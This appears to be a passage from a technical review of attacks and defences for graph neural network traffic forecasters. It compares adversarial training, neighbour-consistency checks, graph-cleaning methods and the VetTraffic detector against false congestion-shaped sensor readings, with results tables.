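| Graph WaveNet | 30.5 / 28.5 / 29.3 | 41.1 / 39.7 / 14.3 | 61.5 / 77.2 / 36.5 |
| STGCN | 29.7 / 33.0 / 26.4 | 47.3 / 45.5 / 13.7 | 64.8 / 65.9 / 26.6 |
| DCRNN | 41.2 / 32.9 / 25.9 | 56.5 / 48.7 / 17.2 | 102.5 / 74.7 / 26.2 |
| STTN | 29.3 / 30.7 / 20.9 | 40.2 / 20.4 / 7.1 | 36.9 / 13.6 / 17.5 |
| STAGGCN | 105.0 / 97.2 / 59.3 | 76.4 / 72.0 / 34.2 | 137.2 / 145.0 / 32.8 |

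RDAT reduced the error in ten of the 15 cases and increased it in five. Zhang calls RDAT "nearly useless" against this attack. That is fair for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, where the error fell only from 41.1 to 39.7 mph, and for STAGGCN on PeMS-D4, where it rose from 137.2 to 145.0. But it is too harsh for STTN, whose error RDAT halved on PEMS-BAY and cut by 63% on PeMS-D4, where RDAT did better than training on the attack itself.

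Zhang concludes that adversarial training protects only against the type of attack it trains on. The results are consistent with this, but the new attack has more than a different shape from RDAT's training attacks. It also runs for 40 steps instead of five and has no fixed limit on the size of a change. Zhang measures error only on the attacked corridor, while Liu, Zhang and Liu averaged it over the whole network. Zhang doesn't give the corridor errors under a norm-bounded attack, saying only that the defences tied, so the table can't show how much of RDAT's weakness is due to the attack's imitation of a traffic jam.

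### Training on false jams

Training on the congestion-shaped attack lowered the error in all 15 cases. The reduction was 55% to 82% on PEMS-BAY but only 4% to 44% on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three networks. The remaining error was large even on PEMS-BAY, where Graph WaveNet's was 14.3 mph, more than seven times its normal error on the corridor.

The protection also weakened when the attack covered a wider area than in training. The table shows the corridor error of forecasters trained on attacks that reach one step beyond the corridor.

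| Model and dataset | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 14.4 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 13.7 | 25.6 | 34.8 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 43.2 |

An attacker who controls more sensors might do more damage to any model, so without matching figures for undefended models, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the defence becoming less effective. For STGCN, the loss of protection looks substantial, because 34.8 mph is almost three-quarters of the 47.3 mph that the one-step attack caused without a defence.

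RDAT's weakness and this pattern may both arise because adversarial training teaches a model to check a suspicious reading against its neighbours, though nobody has tested this. Such a check should fail when the attacker falsifies the neighbours too. RDAT mostly trains with correct readings nearby, while the congestion-shaped attack makes the neighbouring readings match the false jam. A model trained on that attack could learn to rely on sensors two steps away, but a wider attack would falsify those as well.

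### Does rejecting a false jam mean rejecting real ones?

Zhang offers a different explanation. A false jam looks like valid data, so a forecaster that learns to reject it must also reject real congestion. This would be true if the two produced identical readings. Suppose that half the time these readings come from a real jam and traffic then moves at 30 mph, and half the time they come from an attack and traffic continues at 60 mph. A forecast of 45 mph minimizes the mean squared error, but it is wrong by 15 mph in both cases.

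But this argument doesn't explain why RDAT fails. A forecaster that rejected every jam, real or false, would resist the attack well but perform badly in real traffic. RDAT's forecasts, however, still follow the false jam.

Zhang also does not report how forecasters trained on false jams perform in real ones, which is the measurement needed to test the claim. The error on all normal data is a poor substitute, because if jams account for 5% of readings and the forecaster misses them by an extra 5 mph, the overall MAE rises by only 0.25 mph. The 2023 results do set a rough limit for RDAT, whose MAE on normal PEMS-BAY data rose by 0.02 mph. If jams made up 5% of those readings and forecasts for other traffic did not improve, the error in jams rose by at most about 0.4 mph. This gives little sign that RDAT ignores congestion, but RDAT was not trained on false jams.

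Zhang's freeway example also counts against the explanation that the forecaster's error is the unavoidable result of trusting plausible data. Traffic was moving at 68 mph, the false readings were about 59 mph, and the forecaster trained on false jams predicted 54 mph. It still exaggerated a mild slowdown, and repeating the false reading would have given a better forecast.

The best evidence that false and real jams differ comes from Zhang's own detector, VetTraffic, which flagged 62% to 100% of attacks but none of the slowest quarter of normal inputs. A forecaster receives the same readings, so it could in principle learn the same distinction. However, if the network is mostly free-flowing, many readings in the slowest quarter may not come from jams, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would mistake severe congestion for an attack.

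## Trials of detecting and discounting false readings

Adversarial training makes a forecaster less sensitive to false readings without identifying them. An operator can also try to find the false readings and give them less weight. The most detailed trial of this approach on a sensor graph tested VetTraffic, a detector that Zhang built for traffic forecasters. In most cases VetTraffic reduced the damage more than adversarial training alone, but the error on the attacked road stayed well above normal.

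### How neighbours expose a false reading

The simplest check compares each reading with the average of its neighbours. Suppose the five road sensors report 60, 60, 30, 60 and 60 mph. Sensor 3 is 30 mph below its neighbours' average, sensors 2 and 4 are 15 mph above theirs, and sensors 1 and 5 match theirs. A threshold of 20 mph would flag only sensor 3.

The check fails if the attacker falsifies the neighbours' readings too. If the sensors instead report a smooth false jam of 50, 40, 30, 40 and 50 mph, no reading differs from its neighbours' average by more than 10 mph, so the check flags nothing. The residual test in power grids has the same weakness, because it accepts any set of false readings that agree with each other.

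The check can also fail to show which sensor is wrong. If sensors 2 and 4 falsely report 30 mph and the others correctly report 60, every sensor on the line differs from its neighbours' average by 30 mph. An indirect attack creates this problem because it falsifies the readings around the target and leaves the target's own readings correct.

### Replacing suspect readings with estimates

Once the operator has flagged a reading, they can replace it with an estimate from neighbouring sensors, which is known as imputation. Traffic engineers already do this for broken detectors, and Zhang cites methods from 2003 and 2020. In the first example above, replacing sensor 3's reading with its neighbours' average restores the correct 60 mph. In the smooth false jam, the same step gives 40 mph, which is 20 mph too low.

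Imputation can also remove readings of real events. If a crash has just slowed traffic at sensor 3 to 30 mph and the queue has not yet reached sensor 2, the neighbours still report 60. Replacing sensor 3's reading would remove the sign of the crash from the forecaster's input when it is most useful.

Zhang rejects imputation as a defence because it discards the original reading and fails when the attack covers the neighbours. Both arguments are sound, but the preprint does not compare VetTraffic with a version that simply replaces flagged readings.

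### Defences that look for false edges

Researchers had already used the idea of comparing neighbours on other kinds of graphs, where the attacker adds or removes edges. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start from the observation that the most damaging attacks connect nodes that have little in common. Their method adds the following steps to each layer of a GNN:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the two nodes of every edge. It is 1 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
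2. Turn the similarities into weights, so that a node takes more from similar neighbours.
3. Remove edges that score below a threshold.
4. Blend the new weights with those from the previous layer, so that the graph does not change too abruptly.

On Cora, a citation network, an attack on the edges of selected papers cut a GNN's accuracy on those papers to 25.0%, and the defense GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%. The model's accuracy without an attack was 82.6%, but this figure probably covers the whole test set. The model had classified the selected papers correctly before the attack, so GNNGuard recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy than the comparison with 82.6% suggests.

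Pro-GNN, by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learns a cleaned table of edges S while it trains the GNN. It minimises

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖* + γL + λ · ½ Σ Sᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The first term keeps S close to the given graph A, the second favours few edges, and the third favours a simple structure with a few tightly linked groups. L is the GNN's training loss, and the last term penalises edges between nodes whose data x differ. When an attack had altered 25% of the edges in Cora, Pro-GNN raised accuracy from 47.5% to 69.7%. A model that ignored the graph reached 62.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from no longer relying on the damaged graph.

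These methods don't transfer well to sensors. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has changed the edges and left the node data alone, but in most sensor attacks the edges are correct and the readings are false. If sensor 3 falsely reports 30 mph while its neighbours, sensors 2 and 4, report 60, either method would tend to weaken the edges connecting sensor 3 to them. That would protect the forecasts for sensors 2 and 4, but the forecast for sensor 3 would depend even more on its own false reading because the model would give less weight to its neighbours' correct ones.

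Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the speeds. A history of 60, 60, 60 and one of 30, 30, 30 have a similarity of 1, because one is a multiple of the other. An operator would have to subtract the average speed first, or the check would miss a constant false jam.

### Adaptive attacks on graph-cleaning defences

In most early tests of these defences, researchers computed an attack on an undefended GNN and applied the altered graph to the defended one. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, instead tested attackers who know about the defence. They surveyed 49 defences, chose seven popular ones, including GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, before running any experiments, and designed a separate attack for each.

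The researchers generally worked out how a defence filters the graph, then searched for changes that pass the filter. If a component made gradients useless, they replaced it with a smoother approximation while computing the attack, then tested the attack on the complete defence. Their first working attack on a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes took about half an hour. Pro-GNN took more work, because the first attacks succeeded only if the model was trained with the same random seed. The researchers therefore computed the changes on several copies with different seeds.

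The robustness measure combines accuracy over a range of attack budgets. It was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under the usual ones, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GNN. Two other defences, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some of their advantage in some settings. Deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard, probably because a method that prunes suspicious edges cannot restore missing ones.

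Mujkanovic and colleagues obtained the 40% by attacking the edges of two citation networks, so it isn't evidence about false sensor readings. Their method of attack can be applied more easily to sensor data. They point out that if a defence adds a term to its training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack. The congestion-shaped attack does something similar on roads, since it rewards false readings for agreeing with their neighbours, and a consistency check tests for that agreement.

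Testing has only partly improved since then. *KCES*, by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), scores each edge by how much its removal changes an estimate of the model's error, and deletes the edges with the highest scores. Its tests used five existing attacks, none designed with knowledge of this score. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests its cleaning method against an attacker who knows the whole model. But it compares that method with older cleaning methods only under transferred attacks, because the older methods' all-or-nothing decisions about edges block ordinary gradients.

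### How VetTraffic works

VetTraffic looks for false readings instead of false edges. It builds on a forecaster that has already trained on the congestion-shaped attack, and adds a detector and an adapter:

1. **Compare with neighbours in each direction.** For every sensor, VetTraffic computes one gap between its reading and those downstream, and another between its reading and those upstream.
2. **Check changes over time.** A third measure, X_t − 2X_{t−1} + X_{t−2}, is large when the speed changes abruptly. Readings of 60, 60 and 30 give −30, while a steady decline of 60, 55 and 50 gives zero.
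3. **Score each sensor.** A small graph network combines these measures into a suspicion score between 0 (trusted) and 1 (suspect).
4. **Adjust the readings.** The adapter, another small network, receives the readings, the scores, the neighbours' averages and the directional gaps. It calculates a correction, which VetTraffic adds to each reading before passing it to the forecaster.

Measuring a sensor's gap from its upstream and downstream neighbours separately gives more information than a single average. If five successive sensors read 60, 60, 30, 60 and 60 mph, sensor 3 is 30 mph below both neighbours, while sensor 2 differs only from its downstream neighbour and sensor 4 only from its upstream one.

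A fixed threshold on these gaps would still cause false alarms. In a real jam at sensor 4, the readings might be 60, 60, 45, 30 and 60 mph, because traffic speeds up again after the bottleneck. Sensor 4 differs from its neighbours by 15 and 30 mph although its reading is correct. The detector therefore has to learn which combinations of gaps occur in real traffic.

At the start of training, all the weights in the adapter's last layer are zero, so the correction is zero and the forecaster behaves exactly as it did before. Zhang keeps the forecaster's weights fixed and trains only the detector and the adapter. Each step computes a new attack on the complete system and then minimises

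‖F(X̃) − Y‖² + ‖F(X̃′) − Y‖² + λ[BCE(s′, m) + BCE(s, 0)]

F is the fixed forecaster, Y contains the true future speeds, and X̃ and X̃′ are the adjusted versions of the true and the attacked readings. The first term therefore measures the forecast error without an attack, and the second measures it with one. In the other two terms, s and s′ are the suspicion scores for the true and the attacked readings, and m is 1 for each falsified sensor and 0 for the rest. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is small when a score is close to the correct value. For a falsified sensor, it is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.3 if the score is 0.1.

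Zhang keeps the trained adapter with the lowest error under attack on a separate validation set. If none beats the original forecaster there, the correction stays at zero.

Zhang describes the detector's output as an extra input feature and says that the forecaster keeps the raw reading, unlike in imputation. In the printed equation, however, the forecaster receives only the sum of the reading and the adapter's correction, which makes the method closer to imputation than this description suggests. If sensor 3 reports 30 mph, its neighbours average 60 mph and its suspicion score is 0.8, the adapter could learn to add 0.8 × (60 − 30) = 24 and pass on 54 mph, partially replacing the reading with the neighbours' average. The advantage over plain imputation is that the adapter can learn how large the correction should be.

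### Gains over adversarial training

Each cell of the table gives two errors on the attacked corridor, first for the forecaster trained on false jams and then for the same forecaster with VetTraffic added. Errors are in mph for METR-LA (LA) and PEMS-BAY (Bay) and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4 (D4). The one-step attack falsifies readings from the five corridor sensors and their direct neighbours, as in training. The two-step attack also falsifies readings from the sensors next to those neighbours.

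| Model | LA, one step | LA, two steps | Bay, one step | Bay, two steps | D4, one step | D4, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 29.3 / 26.6 | 29.5 / 27.2 | 14.3 / 11.9 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 36.5 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 33.1 |
| STGCN | 26.4 / 26.4 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 13.7 / 12.6 | 25.6 / 22.3 | 26.6 / 19.9 | 32.3 / 21.7 |
| DCRNN | 25.9 / 20.0 | 28.0 / 23.2 | 17.2 / 15.0 | 31.4 / 26.3 | 26.2 / 24.2 | 42.0 / 35.8 |
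| STTN | 20.9 / 21.8 | 23.6 / 23.8 | 7.1 / 5.6 | 21.0 / 15.6 | 17.5 / 17.2 | 21.1 / 20.4 |
| STAGGCN | 59.3 / 50.0 | 61.5 / 52.3 | 34.2 / 27.1 | 40.4 / 33.2 | 32.8 / 32.4 | 34.4 / 34.1 |

VetTraffic lowered the error in 13 of the 15 combinations under each attack. Under the one-step attack, the reductions ranged from 1% to 25%. Both exceptions were in Los Angeles. STGCN's error did not change, because no trained adapter did better than the original forecaster on the validation set. STTN's error rose from 20.9 to 21.8 mph, which Zhang attributes to the attacker exploiting the adapter itself.

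Some of the 13 gains could be due to chance. On PeMS-D4, the gains for STTN and STAGGCN under the one-step attack were only 0.3 and 0.4 vehicles. Zhang repeated the training with different random seeds for only three combinations, where the standard deviation was up to 0.4. VetTraffic's 13 gains are also measured only against training on false jams. For STTN on PeMS-D4, RDAT had an error of 13.6 vehicles, lower than VetTraffic's 17.2.

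Large errors remain. On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet with VetTraffic was off by 11.9 mph on the attacked corridor, about six times its normal error of 1.9 mph. STTN had the smallest error relative to normal on that dataset, at 5.6 mph compared with 2.1 mph. As of October 2026, no independent replication of these results is known.

Zhang also tested simpler versions of the defence on three combinations. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the full version reduced the error from 14.2 to 11.8 mph, while a plain detector without the directional gaps, which compare readings with those upstream and downstream, reduced it only to 13.8 mph. On PeMS-D4, the plain detector did slightly better than the full version, with an error of 31.2 vehicles against 32.1.

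The preprint reports no loss of accuracy on normal data and says that the zero start guarantees this, but the guarantee holds only until the adapter starts to learn. After that, accuracy on normal data depends on the first term of the training loss, and the rule for choosing the final version uses only the error under attack. The results tables do not list the defended forecasters' errors on normal data.

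### Wider attacks and an attacker who knows the detector

Zhang argues that a detector generalises better than adversarial training because it learns to recognise violations of traffic physics rather than the details of one attack. The two-step results partly support this. Of the 13 combinations in which VetTraffic had an advantage, that advantage grew in nine and shrank in four, three of them in Los Angeles.

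For Graph WaveNet, the advantage kept growing as the attacks reached farther from the corridor, to 3.5 mph on PEMS-BAY and 6.2 vehicles on PeMS-D4 at three steps. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, it rose from 1.1 to 3.3 mph at two steps, then fell to 2.0 mph at three steps, where the error with VetTraffic was 32.8 mph. All of these attacks are wider versions of the one used in training. A stricter test of generalisation would use a different kind of false reading, such as a recording of an earlier real jam on the same road.

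In the main tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the whole system but did not try to avoid suspicion. A second attacker, tested on Graph WaveNet with PEMS-BAY, also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, which raised VetTraffic's error from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Zhang concludes that this attacker gained little because the error was still below the 14.2 mph of the forecaster without VetTraffic. But the attacker removed about three-quarters of VetTraffic's benefit, reducing it from 2.3 to 0.6 mph. This is the most important result for judging the defence, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

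The number of attack steps mattered more. VetTraffic's error rose from 5.1 after ten steps to 23.8 after 80. Zhang uses this to rule out gradient masking, in which a defence seems strong only because it gives the attacker useless gradients. If the gradients were useless, extra steps would not help much. But the result also means the main tests, which stopped at 40 steps, did not measure the worst case. The preprint gives no matching figure for the forecaster without VetTraffic, so it is unclear how much of the defence's advantage would remain under a longer attack.

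### Telling false jams from real congestion

A detector that flagged every jam would be useless to a traffic centre. VetTraffic flagged 62% to 100% of attacks but none of the slowest quarter of normal inputs (see the section on adversarial training). Those slow inputs had an average suspicion score of 0.01.

Zhang also reports an AUC of 0.996 to 1.0, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen slow input. With scores separated this well, an operator could probably lower the alarm threshold and catch many of the missed attacks while raising few false alarms.

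These figures may not hold for an attacker who tries to keep the scores low, because the preprint reports only the forecast error for that attack, not the share flagged. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could also wrongly flag a real event that resembles an attack. A crash, for example, can produce a sudden boundary between slow and fast traffic, and such events may be rare even among the slowest quarter of inputs. A test on recorded crashes would show how often the detector wrongly flags them.

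### The freeway case

An example from the Bay Area shows how the defences act on a mild attack. Traffic on a five-sensor corridor was moving at 68.1 mph. The attacker lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph and also falsified those of the neighbouring sensors, so the change would look like the start of a jam. The table shows Graph WaveNet's forecasts, with added travel times calculated for a five-mile corridor. The last row shows the result if a forecaster repeated the false reading.

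| Forecaster | Forecast | Error | Added travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31 mph | 37 mph | 5 min 16 s (120%) |
| Trained on false jams | 53.9 mph | 14.2 mph | 70 s (26%) |
| With VetTraffic | 60.3 mph | 7.8 mph | 34 s (13%) |
| Repeating the false reading | 58.6 mph | 9.5 mph | 43 s (16%) |

The 26% that Zhang reports for the attack is thus the adversarially trained model's figure, and VetTraffic cut that model's error almost in half.

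The detector worked well here, raising suspicion on the corridor from 0 to 1 because the readings were well below what the upstream and downstream sensors implied and changed too smoothly over time. The attack penalises sudden changes to make the false readings look realistic, but the resulting smoothness helped expose it. An attacker could respond by adding small fluctuations like those in real traffic.

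The system corrected the false readings much less effectively than it detected them. Although the detector classified the readings as false with certainty, the forecast was only 1.7 mph higher than the false reading and still 7.8 mph below the true speed. An operator might benefit more from responding to the alarm by sending someone to check the sensors or switching to historical averages for that road. Zhang did not test either response.

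### Detectors in other networks

Outside traffic applications, few detection defences have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade a specific defence. In power grids, one attack got past a physics check about three-quarters of the time without access to the detector, so an adaptive attack could do better.

*INTARG* (2026) lists several defences for time-series models. One uses a diffusion model to remove an attacker's changes from power-system data before classification, and others look for unusual statistics in the input or in the model's internal values. The paper does not report whether anyone tested these defences against adaptive attacks. It also presents an alternative to another attack. The alternative alters readings only when the forecaster is confident, and it was harder to detect. A detector that looks for long runs of false readings might miss such an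 attack.

Graph-based detectors also monitor computer networks, including those that connect industrial sensors. *Defense-Aware Temporal Graph Neural Network for fault-tolerant intrusion detection in IIoT–5G environments* (2026) reports adversarial robustness of at least 91.3% for a detector trained on FGSM and PGD attacks. Its abstract does not mention testing against attacks designed to defeat the finished detector.

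*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the detectors it studied had been tested only on traffic without adversarial changes. It tried an adaptive attack in which the intruder uses the detector's own scoring to choose harmless-looking connections and surrounds a malicious connection with them. The attack's success rate is the share of detected malicious connections that it hides. In four of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, the detector had flagged no malicious connections before the attack, so the attack had nothing to hide.
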